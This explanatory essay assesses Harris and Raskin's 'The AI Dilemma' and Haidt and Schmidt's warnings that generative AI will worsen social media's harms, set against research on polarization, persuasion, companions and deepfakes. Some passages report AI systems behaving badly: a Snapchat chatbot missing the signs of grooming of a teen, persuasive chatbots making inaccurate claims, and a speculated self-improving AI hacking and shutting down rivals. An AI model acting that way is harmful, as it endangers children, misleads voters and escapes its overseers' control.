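# The Center for Humane Technology and Jonathan Haidt on AI as a Worse Form of Social Media

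## The critics and their case against social media

In 2023 two pairs of social media critics turned to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request instead of only ranking or recommending what people made. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma", and Jonathan Haidt and Eric Schmidt wrote an essay for The Atlantic. Both pairs argued that social media had already harmed democracies by deepening political hostility and eroding trust, and that generative AI would make the harm worse. Their forecast therefore rests on a claim about social media, and researchers still disagree about how much of that claim is true.

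### Who the critics are

Harris worked at Google as a design ethicist before he became a public critic of the industry. Raskin is an interface designer best known for infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts so that a page never ends. In 2018 they helped found the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against products designed to hold people's attention even when that harms them. The argument reached a mass audience through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary in which Harris and other former technology employees describe how they and their colleagues built products to keep people looking.

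Haidt is a social psychologist at New York University's Stern School of Business, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Haidt writes in *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy*, a post introducing their essay, that Schmidt contacted him after reading a draft of one of his earlier essays, and that they met for lunch in October 2022. Schmidt had by then decided that Silicon Valley had been naive about connecting everybody, in part because partisanship and us-versus-them conflict had turned out to drive use so strongly.

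Haidt is at least as well known for a separate claim, that social media contributed substantially to the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety. Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue this in *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report. They call the chapter the case for the prosecution and say that many researchers disagree, among them the psychologist Candice Odgers. She has argued that most of the data are correlational and that teenagers who are already struggling may simply use social media more.

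### How the harm is supposed to happen

Most social media companies charge users nothing and sell advertisers access to them, so a company earns more when people stay longer. This business of winning people's time and selling it to advertisers is called the attention economy. Companies usually measure attention by engagement, which includes clicks, shares and viewing time. To raise engagement, engineers train ranking systems on past behavior to predict which posts each user is most likely to engage with, and the systems put those posts at the top of the feed.

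If attacks on the other side draw more clicks than calm posts do, a system that ranks posts by expected clicks will show more attacks, even if nobody instructed it to prefer them, and people who want an audience will learn to write them. The critics say that over the years this leads to affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of people because they support the other political side, as distinct from disagreement on policy. They say it also leads to a loss of trust in the institutions that the angry posts are about. All of this can happen without bad intentions at the company, as long as somebody chose a target that seemed harmless at the time, so the critics expect it to happen again with a new technology.

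Haidt (2022), in *Why the Past 10 Years of American Life Have Been Uniquely Stupid*, gave the fullest version of the argument. He wrote that social media weakened the three things that hold large, diverse democracies together: social capital (wide social networks with high levels of trust), strong institutions, and shared stories.

Haidt considers early Facebook and Myspace fairly harmless because users mostly posted photos and family news, and Facebook showed friends' posts newest first. In 2009, Facebook added the "Like" button and Twitter added "Retweet", which Facebook copied with "Share". The Share button reached smartphones in 2012. Likes also produced data on what engaged people, which Facebook used to build algorithms that picked posts for each user. Haidt argues that by 2013, posting had changed because thousands of strangers could make a person briefly famous or subject them to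 mass abuse, and people adjusted what they said accordingly.

Haidt cites the political scientists Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen, who found across eight studies that being online does not make most people more hostile. It lets a small number of aggressive people reach many more victims, and everyone else withdraws from political discussion. This part of the argument does not involve persuasion. Haidt also grants that American polarization began rising decades before Facebook existed. He claims that the new design made an existing problem much worse, and made it dangerous to be seen getting along with the other side.

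### The evidence on polarization and trust

In 2022, Haidt relied on a working-paper version of a large review, which he and Schmidt quoted again in their 2023 essay. The published version, *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022), covered 496 articles. Most of the articles that measured trust in institutions found that it was lower where people used more digital media, and most of those on polarization and populism found more of both. Digital media use was also associated with more political participation and, less consistently, with more political knowledge. The benefits appeared mostly in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and the harms mostly in Europe and the United States.

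This support for Haidt is weaker than it looks, because the review's causal analysis covers only 24 of the 496 articles, about 5 percent. Nearly all the rest report correlations, which cannot show whether social media makes people distrustful or distrustful people spend more time on it. The 24 causal articles mostly find effects in the same direction as the others. But the review counts everything from broadband access to individual posts as "digital media", and one of the experiments on trust tested the effect of setting people's browsers to open on partisan news sites, which is little evidence about feeds.

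The largest direct tests come from the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics run experiments on consenting users.

- Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a newest-first feed for three months. People spent much less time on the platforms. Their affective polarization did not change significantly.
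- Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, also for three months, in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary; by convention an effect of 0.2 is small.)
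- Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid a random 27 percent of them to leave for six weeks. The effects on polarization and on the perceived legitimacy of the election were close to zero.
- *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports the removal of political ads for random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, again with no detectable effect on polarization.

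Another experiment is the most relevant to Haidt's history of social media, because it removed reshared posts from the feed, which undid part of the Share button's effect. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but that their polarization, trust in the media and confidence in political institutions did not change.

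These results are awkward for the critics, but there are reasons not to treat them as final. Michael Wagner, the academic appointed by the project to monitor it, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Facebook also changed its algorithm during the study period to slow false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these emergency measures reduced misinformation in the ordinary ranked feed, which Guess and colleagues used as their comparison. This weakens their findings on misinformation more than those on polarization.

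All experiments of this type have a more serious limit. Allcott and colleagues point out that removing some people from Facebook for a few weeks cannot show what would happen if Facebook disappeared, because news outlets, politicians and everyone's friends would then behave differently too. Haidt's claim is about that larger effect, which would include moderates who stopped arguing about politics because strangers were abusive in 2014 and will not start again because a researcher reordered their feeds in 2020.

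Experiments outside Meta have since found more of an effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users of X (formerly Twitter) to the ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them finished. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events, including Ukraine and the investigations into Donald Trump, in a conservative direction by 0.12. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because it had already led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterward. If so, the 2020 experiments could have missed effects that were already in place, because they also took away something users already had. The study found that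 switching in either direction had no effect on affective polarization, meaning how much people dislike the other party, and those estimates were precise.

To change that dislike, researchers had to target hostile posts directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, a preprint of work that *Science* published in 2025. They built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes and then moved them up or down the feed on X. The experiment had 1,256 participants and altered feeds for a week. People who saw fewer such posts warmed to the opposing party by 2.11 points on a 100-point scale, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.15 or as high as 4.06. People who saw more cooled by 2.48 points. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues equate these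 changes with about three years of the long-run national trend.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test so far, which covered 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. The study used a browser extension to compare the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives, which variously promoted posts likely to appeal across party lines, demoted toxic ones or added reliable news. Together the alternatives lowered affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, whereas it had grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over recent decades. The alternatives had no effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers,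 so most phone use was unaffected, and the researchers expect a larger effect if a platform made the same change for everyone.

The newer results and the 2020 ones conflict less than they seem to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of about 0.12 standard deviations or more, so their study could easily have missed an effect of 0.03. What a feed contains probably does affect how people feel about their opponents, but only slightly. None of these experiments can show whether such small effects add up across a society over fifteen years, which is the question the critics care about.

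The evidence for the middle of the causal chain is also mixed. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found support in a controlled experiment for the feedback loop the critics describe. Stray and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which toxic content increased engagement. On X, however, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. When Stray and colleagues changed the ranking, time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose by about 20 seconds a day on X. Platforms may be able to reduce divisiveness with less loss of profit than the critics suppose.

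Haidt answered the sceptics before most of this research came out. In *Yes, Social Media Really is Undermining Democracy* (2022), he wrote that scientists start by assuming no harm and then need a couple of years to publish a study, five or more to produce reviews, and sometimes decades to agree, while a platform can change dramatically in a few years. Gauthier and colleagues, for example, ran their experiment in 2023 and published it in 2026, and X can alter its algorithm at any time. This delay is a good reason not to treat the lack of consensus as proof that social media is harmless, but it is not evidence of harm, and the same problem applies just as much to the older studies that Haidt cites in his favor.

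### Gatekeepers instead of algorithms

The philosopher Dan Williams agrees that platforms reward bad content but thinks the critics have the main cause wrong. In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), which Public Seminar republished from his newsletter, he argues that social media's most important political effect was to remove gatekeepers. Editors and broadcasters used to decide which opinions reached a mass audience, and they excluded many popular ones. Once anyone could publish, those opinions became visible, and the people who held them discovered how many others agreed, as did ambitious politicians.

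Williams's evidence is mostly about what people already believed before social media. The political scientist Joe Uscinski and others have found that conspiracy beliefs are no more common now than in the past. Laurenz Guenther has documented that European voters are far more conservative than their representatives on cultural issues such as immigration. The gap is as large as the one between the average conservative and the average socialist member of parliament. Populist views were therefore already popular before they became visible. Williams accepts that engagement ranking makes popular content worse than it would otherwise be. But he says the same algorithms would produce a very different feed if everyone on social media were like the political scientist Francis Fukuyama.

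This account fits the 2020 experiments well, because if people brought their views with them, leaving Facebook for six weeks should not change much. It fits less well with the findings of Gauthier and colleagues. They found that X's algorithm showed posts from news organizations 58 percent less often than the chronological feed did and posts from political activists 27 percent more often, and that some users' opinions then shifted. The company's software therefore partly determined what people saw. Williams could reply that the shift came mainly from Republicans and Independents, who were presumably receptive already. His larger historical claim is no easier to test than Haidt's, because there is no version of the 2010s with the gatekeepers still in place to compare against.

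The two accounts also suggest different worries about AI. If Haidt is right, the main concern is what AI companies train their products to maximize. On Williams's view, it matters more whether AI systems bring back some form of gatekeeping.

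## The AI Dilemma: Harris and Raskin's argument and its predictions

Harris and Raskin gave "The AI Dilemma" on March 9, 2023, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Harris later said in a podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, that they interviewed 100 leading people in AI that January and then took the talk to New York, Washington and San Francisco. In the talk, also transcribed by The Singju Post, they present the history of social media as an example of a general pattern and ask their audience, some of whom worked in the industry, to act before it repeats.

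### The argument

Harris and Raskin describe the pattern in three rules. First, inventing a technology creates new responsibilities, which the law takes time to catch up with. Americans, for example, had no legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras made people want one. Second, if the technology confers power, it starts a race. Third, if the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, because no single company can stop it by dropping out.

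Harris and Raskin call social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, meaning the software that decides what appears in a feed, which Raskin calls "curation AI". Harris blames addiction, shortened attention spans, polarization, fake news and the "breakdown of democracy" on the companies' race for engagement. "Second contact" is with generative AI, or "creation AI".

Harris and Raskin see the problem as urgent because of what they call entanglement. Harris said that by the time people understood the damage from social media, journalism, elections, national security and teenagers' social lives all depended on the platforms, and regulators could no longer change one without affecting the others. Generative AI had not yet reached that stage in March 2023, so there was still time to act.

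Harris and Raskin spent much of the talk explaining why the new AI models differed from earlier voice assistants, which had disappointed users. Since 2017, researchers have increasingly used one design, the transformer, for text, images, sound and computer code, so an advance in one field helps all of them. Models had also gained abilities that nobody predicted. They could do arithmetic once they reached a certain size, and a model trained to answer questions in English began answering them in Persian. Harris and Raskin concluded that a company cannot know what it is releasing. Their most alarming example was ChatGPT's knowledge of research-grade chemistry, which they said people discovered only after the product had more than 100 million users.

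Harris and Raskin expected scams using voices cloned from three seconds of audio, automated hacking, blackmail, and propaganda tailored to each recipient. They also expected that people in general would lose the ability to tell what is real. They said 2024 would be "the last human election", because whoever had more computing power would win the elections after it.

Harris and Raskin present AI's harms as a sequel to those of social media, but they give a different cause. Feeds did harm because people chose to optimize them for engagement. Harris remarks in passing that second contact is "not even optimizing for anything particularly" and that the damage will come from the capabilities themselves. Engagement returns as an objective only later in the talk, when they predict that companies will compete for intimacy with their users.

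Most of the predicted harms don't depend on whether social media feeds polarize people. A voice-cloning scam, for example, would work just as well if Facebook had never ranked a post. The case for these harms is therefore unaffected by evidence that feeds polarize people, or by the 2020 experiments that found they barely do. The history of social media does support the part of the argument about races and entanglement. Companies put a product in front of billions of people before anyone knew its effects, and nobody has found an easy way to undo it.

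Because Harris and Raskin traced the danger to the models' capabilities and not to a bad objective that could be corrected, they wanted companies to slow the public deployment of large language models while research continued. Developers would have to show that a system was safe, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. Harris and Raskin also relayed proposals that companies should check who their customers are before giving them access to a new model, and should be liable for damage even if the model leaks. Facebook, for example, had just released a model to researchers, and within days somebody had leaked it to the message board 4chan.

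They also answered the objection that slowing down would mean losing to China. They said Chinese developers were following American ones, with help from openly released American models. They added that reckless deployment weakens the country that allows it, as they believe social media did. This answer is reasonable for public products, but their remedy left companies free to race inside their own laboratories, a gap that is larger now than it was in 2023.

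### Half of AI researchers

Near the start, Harris said that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10 percent or greater chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. He asked whether anyone would board a plane if half its engineers gave it the same chance of crashing. The extinction figure became the best-known line of the talk, but it was an odd opening, since he and Raskin then said that the "AGI apocalypse", in which AI escapes human control and destroys its makers, was a real concern but not their subject.

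The claim about half of AI researchers comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. Only a random subset saw the question about losing control. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 162 people answered it. The median answer was 10 percent, so the claim rests on 81 people.

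Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of technology panics, called the claim false in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She objected that the sample was small and that the survey's staff and funders already worried about extinction. The sample size is the weaker objection, because if the 162 were typical of the people invited, chance would move the figure by only about 8 percentage points either way. The group repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 respondents. Of the 661 who got the same question, 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or higher.

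It is harder to tell whether the respondents were typical, because 83 percent of those invited in 2022 did not reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* includes some reassuring evidence from the 2023 survey. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median as everybody else, 5 percent. It therefore seems unlikely that the result came from worried researchers volunteering in large numbers.

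A bigger problem is that Harris said "extinct", but the survey had asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes outcomes people could survive. The talk also used the version of the question that drew the highest answers. A different 149 people were asked a broader version, about AI advances causing the same outcome by any route. Their median answer was 5 percent, even though the broader risk includes the narrower one and so should be at least as likely. On a question that went to all respondents, about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, the share giving a probability of at least 10 percent fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which forecasters with strong track records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and AI experts put it at 3 percent.

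A fair version of the claim is that between 40 and 50 percent of the AI researchers who answered see at least a 10 percent chance of something as bad as extinction. That is still a startling belief for researchers to hold about their own work. But the comparison with the plane is poor, because aircraft engineers can draw on crash data, whereas these researchers were guessing about machines that did not exist and changed their guesses when the question changed.

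### AlphaPersuade

In the one prediction specific enough to test, Raskin said a program he called AlphaPersuade would be better at persuasion than any known human. It would be trained like AlphaGo, which became better than any human at the board game Go by playing against itself millions of times. Two AI players would each get a secret topic and try to make the other say positive things about it, and the one that succeeded more often would win.

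Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tried a different way to build persuasive chatbots, using data from conversations with people. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, talked for about nine minutes on average with one of 19 models set up to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would shift opinion, then used it to select from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This increased the persuasive effect of the open models they tried it on by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. With this method, a small open model was about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so persuasive AI need not be limited to those with the most computing power.

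Harris and Raskin had warned of "perfectly personalized narratives", but personalization added less than half a point to the persuasive effect. Models were most persuasive when told to argue with facts and evidence, and the more checkable claims they made, the more they changed people's views.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. About 62 percent of claims by a 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when the researchers told it to rely on information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent. Lying does not appear to explain the persuasiveness, because an instruction to fabricate evidence made one model less accurate without making it more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to keep producing facts runs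 short of true ones.

Lin and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*. They had chatbots campaign for real candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters toward her by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters toward him by about 1.5 points. The effects in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points. In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right.

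None of this shows that AI is more persuasive than people. To test that, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited human opponents and paid them to win. The opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and researched them for about eight hours. After losing, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how far each group shifted people's opinions in conversation, on average, and how much further AI shifted them.

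| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual did better than the AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance. In another experiment, people talked with either AI or canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. They could then donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, and the canvassers increased them by just under 7 pence.

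Raskin was right about the ability, at least in typed conversation, but mostly wrong about where it would come from. AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage seems to have come more from being able to produce 37 checkable claims in a conversation than from insight into its opponent's mind. That is still worrying, because participants were largely unable to tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

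The effect on elections is less clear. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to a conversation about politics, which most voters avoid. Harris and Raskin had described bots that build relationships with people over years to persuade them. These experiments tested only 15-minute conversations between strangers, so they leave that possibility open.

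### The race to intimacy

Harris and Raskin returned to social media's business model when they discussed relationships with AI. They said companies that once competed for attention would now compete to hold the closest relationship in a user's life, and Raskin expected AlphaPersuade to operate within that relationship. They pointed to Replika, which sells an AI companion (a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant), and to Snapchat, which had just added a chatbot called My AI.

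Raskin had tested My AI that same day by posing as a 13-year-old. He told it about a new friend from Snapchat who was 18 years older and was planning a surprise trip out of state. My AI replied that this sounded like fun. When he added that the two would have sex for the first time on the trip, the chatbot recommended waiting until ready and practicing safe sex, then offered ideas for setting the mood. Its replies did not identify the situation as child grooming.

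This example makes a strong case for testing products before giving them to teenagers. It is weaker evidence of a race to intimacy, because a clumsy homework helper could have failed in the same way. Better evidence of that race is that Snapchat put the chatbot at the top of users' friends lists, where it was available even when their human friends were asleep.

AI companions have since become common. For *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Common Sense Media (2025) surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for friendship, emotional support or other social purposes. Harris and Raskin expected roughly this level of adoption, though adoption alone does not show that anyone is worse off.

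*The Rise of AI Companions*, a preprint by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), is based on a survey of more than 1,100 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters. Those who used it for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it heavily, confided in it a great deal and had little support from other people. But people with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship there. Loneliness could therefore explain both the use and the lower well-being, the same problem Odgers raised about teenagers and social media.

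The Center for Humane Technology has acted before the research is settled. It advised on Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, filed in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user, died by suicide. Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. The settlement did not determine whether the product caused his death, and a single death could not show how companions affect most users. But lawsuits can reveal how a company designed its product, and the race to intimacy is a claim about design. The center's involvement also makes it a party to the argument, which matters when weighing its statements about companions.

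### From social media to the arms race

The talk's forecast about speed has held up best. Raskin said that professional forecasters in 2021 had expected AI to take four years to reach 52 percent on a test of competition-level mathematics, and that it passed 50 percent in less than one. He warned that even people who understood exponential growth would keep underestimating it. In July 2026, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had earned perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People who followed the talk's advice to expect more than seemed reasonable would have been better prepared for 2026 than most of its critics.

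Harris and Raskin's argument has changed as the technology has developed. In a November 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Harris described a race among a few chief executives to build AI that matches people at most mental work, said the next two years would be critical, and urged people to protest. In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, Raskin said that automating coding leads toward AI that improves itself, and that whoever gets there first could theoretically gain a runaway lead, including the power to hack its rivals and shut down their AI. The 2023 talk had already said that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can make stronger versions of itself, but as one step in an argument about releasing products too soon.

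More people now share Harris and Raskin's concern about AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger, of the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Harris hopes the documentary *The AI Doc* will do for AI what *The Social Dilemma* did for social media. However, Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) calls both *The Social Dilemma* and "The AI Dilemma" manipulative and full of misinformation, and treats Harris's endorsement as a warning about the film.

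Slowing public deployment, the earlier remedy, also fits the new emphasis less well. It makes sense if the danger is a chatbot in a 13-year-old's list of friends, but it does little about a company that automates its own research, because the company can do that without releasing anything. In 2023 Harris and Raskin said they did not want to stop research. If they are right about self-improving AI, someone would have to restrain what the companies build and use internally. Social media offers little guidance on how to do that, since its harms came from products that everyone could see.

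## Haidt and Schmidt's four threats and five reforms

In *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic*, published in The Atlantic in May 2023, Haidt and Schmidt focused more on social media than Harris and Raskin had two months earlier. They set aside what AI might do if it developed desires of its own and asked what companies, foreign agents and ordinary users would do with it on existing platforms. They described four threats, all of which they called imminent, and proposed five reforms.

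### The four threats

The essay's argument about trust starts with a 2018 remark by Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, that the way to deal with the media was to "flood the zone with shit." Haidt and Schmidt took this to mean that propaganda can work without convincing anybody, as long as there is enough of it to keep people disoriented, distrustful and angry. They expected generative AI to let anyone do this without skill or money, largely through deepfakes, AI-made audio, images or video of real people saying or doing things they never said or did.

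Haidt and Schmidt argued that fake images erode trust even when people quickly dismiss them, as they did the fake photos of police arresting Trump in the spring of 2023. Some observers found that quick dismissal reassuring, but Haidt and Schmidt thought every fake that people hear about, even a harmless one of the pope in a puffer jacket, gives them another reason to doubt the next real picture. People then become "far freer to believe whatever they want to believe," and trust in institutions and fellow citizens keeps falling. In his own post about the essay, Haidt also predicted a more direct route to polarization, a flood of realistic video evidence that the other side is "worse than Hitler."

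Haidt and Schmidt also expected AI influencers tailored to each user. They asked readers to imagine a casino that could build a separate slot machine for every customer, with pictures, sounds and payouts chosen to suit that person's weaknesses. They wrote that social media feeds already work roughly like this, and that generative AI would add charming greeters and croupiers designed from a profile of the customer and from the photos, messages and voices of the customer's friends. A betting site, for example, could offer a flirtatious companion who watches the game with a user and encourages bigger bets. Later persuasion experiments found little benefit from personalizing political arguments, but they did not test a companion of this kind.

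Adolescents would be easier targets for the same techniques because the parts of the brain that restrain impulses are still developing. Haidt and Schmidt predicted that AI would soon generate much of what children watch and make it more engaging than anything people could produce. They also thought companies would profit most from artificial friends that indulge a child and require nothing in return, which is poor practice for friendship with people.

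The remaining threat they described was that AI would strengthen authoritarian states, which could use it to track their citizens and manipulate people at home and abroad. The essay's examples concern who controls a feed. When Russia invaded Ukraine, for instance, the version of TikTok available to Russians quickly filled with pro-Russian content. A better example of what generative AI adds came in October 2026, when OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of them.

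### The forecast for 2024

Haidt and Schmidt asked readers to imagine that "within the next 18 months," in time for the 2024 presidential election, a malevolent deity would increase social media's effects on polarization, social fragmentation, disinformation and mental health, and then keep increasing them.

Disinformation is the easiest of these to check. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation.

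Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that in each of the 39 deceptive cases, making a similar fake without AI, using actors, voice impersonators or photo editors, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a News Literacy Project count that found "cheap fakes" made with ordinary editing were seven times as common as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. They argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does, because people mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe. A crude fake is enough for those people, and a better one will not persuade people on the other side.

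The cost estimate does not fully answer Haidt and Schmidt, because their argument was about volume, and hiring an actor ten thousand times would be expensive. The small number of cases is stronger evidence against their forecast, since a flood should have produced more than 78. The database surely missed some, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, but another tracker covering a longer period listed only 133.

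After reviewing the research, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay similarly conclude in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* that people have overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes, though they leave room for weak indirect effects. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* objects that calling 2024 the "AI election that wasn't" is as hasty as the earlier alarm, because so little data exists. That objection is fair for hidden effects, but Haidt and Schmidt predicted effects large enough to notice, and those they predicted from deepfakes did not appear on time.

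*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation for the restraint in 2024. It found that political consultants, influencers and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it for promotion, because hidden deception carried legal and reputational risks. If so, the restraint depended partly on norms, which can change from one election to the next.

### The 2026 midterms

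They did change in the United States. Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*, describes campaigns that were wary of generative AI in 2025 and less so a year later. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads by May 2026. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the count at 164 by early September. By October 11 it was 220, with $137 million spent on them. These are undercounts because the project relies on news reports, disclaimers and what its own staff notice, so it is most likely to miss the ads that hide their use of AI well.

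Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the final total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which would put 2024 spending at about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups made 90 percent of the ads.

*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes several attack ads made with AI. An ad from the campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with crayon. A political action committee's ad in Michigan showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with a card that read "Death to America." That ad included a written and spoken notice that it had used AI, but ads that mocked Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia with invented beauty treatments had no such notice.

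This is much closer to what Haidt and Schmidt described, though it came about two years late. They worried about a technology that would put propaganda within anyone's reach, but the most visible deepfakes of 2026 came from campaigns and committees that could have afforded actors. Groups spent the $187 million to get the ads seen, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier argument that AI makes content cheap to produce but not cheap to distribute.

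The ads do not seem to have won the election. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republicans suffered heavy losses and that Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his race. This is weak evidence about the ads' effect, since the president's party usually loses ground in midterms and nobody knows how the same races would have gone without the ads. It is even weaker evidence against Haidt and Schmidt's argument, because they had said that fakes could do harm without persuading anyone.

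### Doubt without deception

Nate Persily, who studies AI and elections at Stanford, made the same point during the campaign. He told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that he was more worried that bad actors could dismiss something real as a deepfake than that a fake would dupe people. Researchers call the advantage this gives them the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan list it among AI's real dangers but leave it out of their study, so their findings do not count against this part of the essay.

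In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by calling true reports of their misconduct false. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real misconduct, followed in some cases by an invented denial from the politician. The denial raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. It worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and it did not lower trust in the media in general.

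The video result, which matters most here, suggests that people still treated footage as proof when Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran the experiments, before convincing AI video became easy to make. Haidt and Schmidt's argument implies that this protection should weaken as people see more fakes. Someone would have to repeat the experiments now to find out whether it has.

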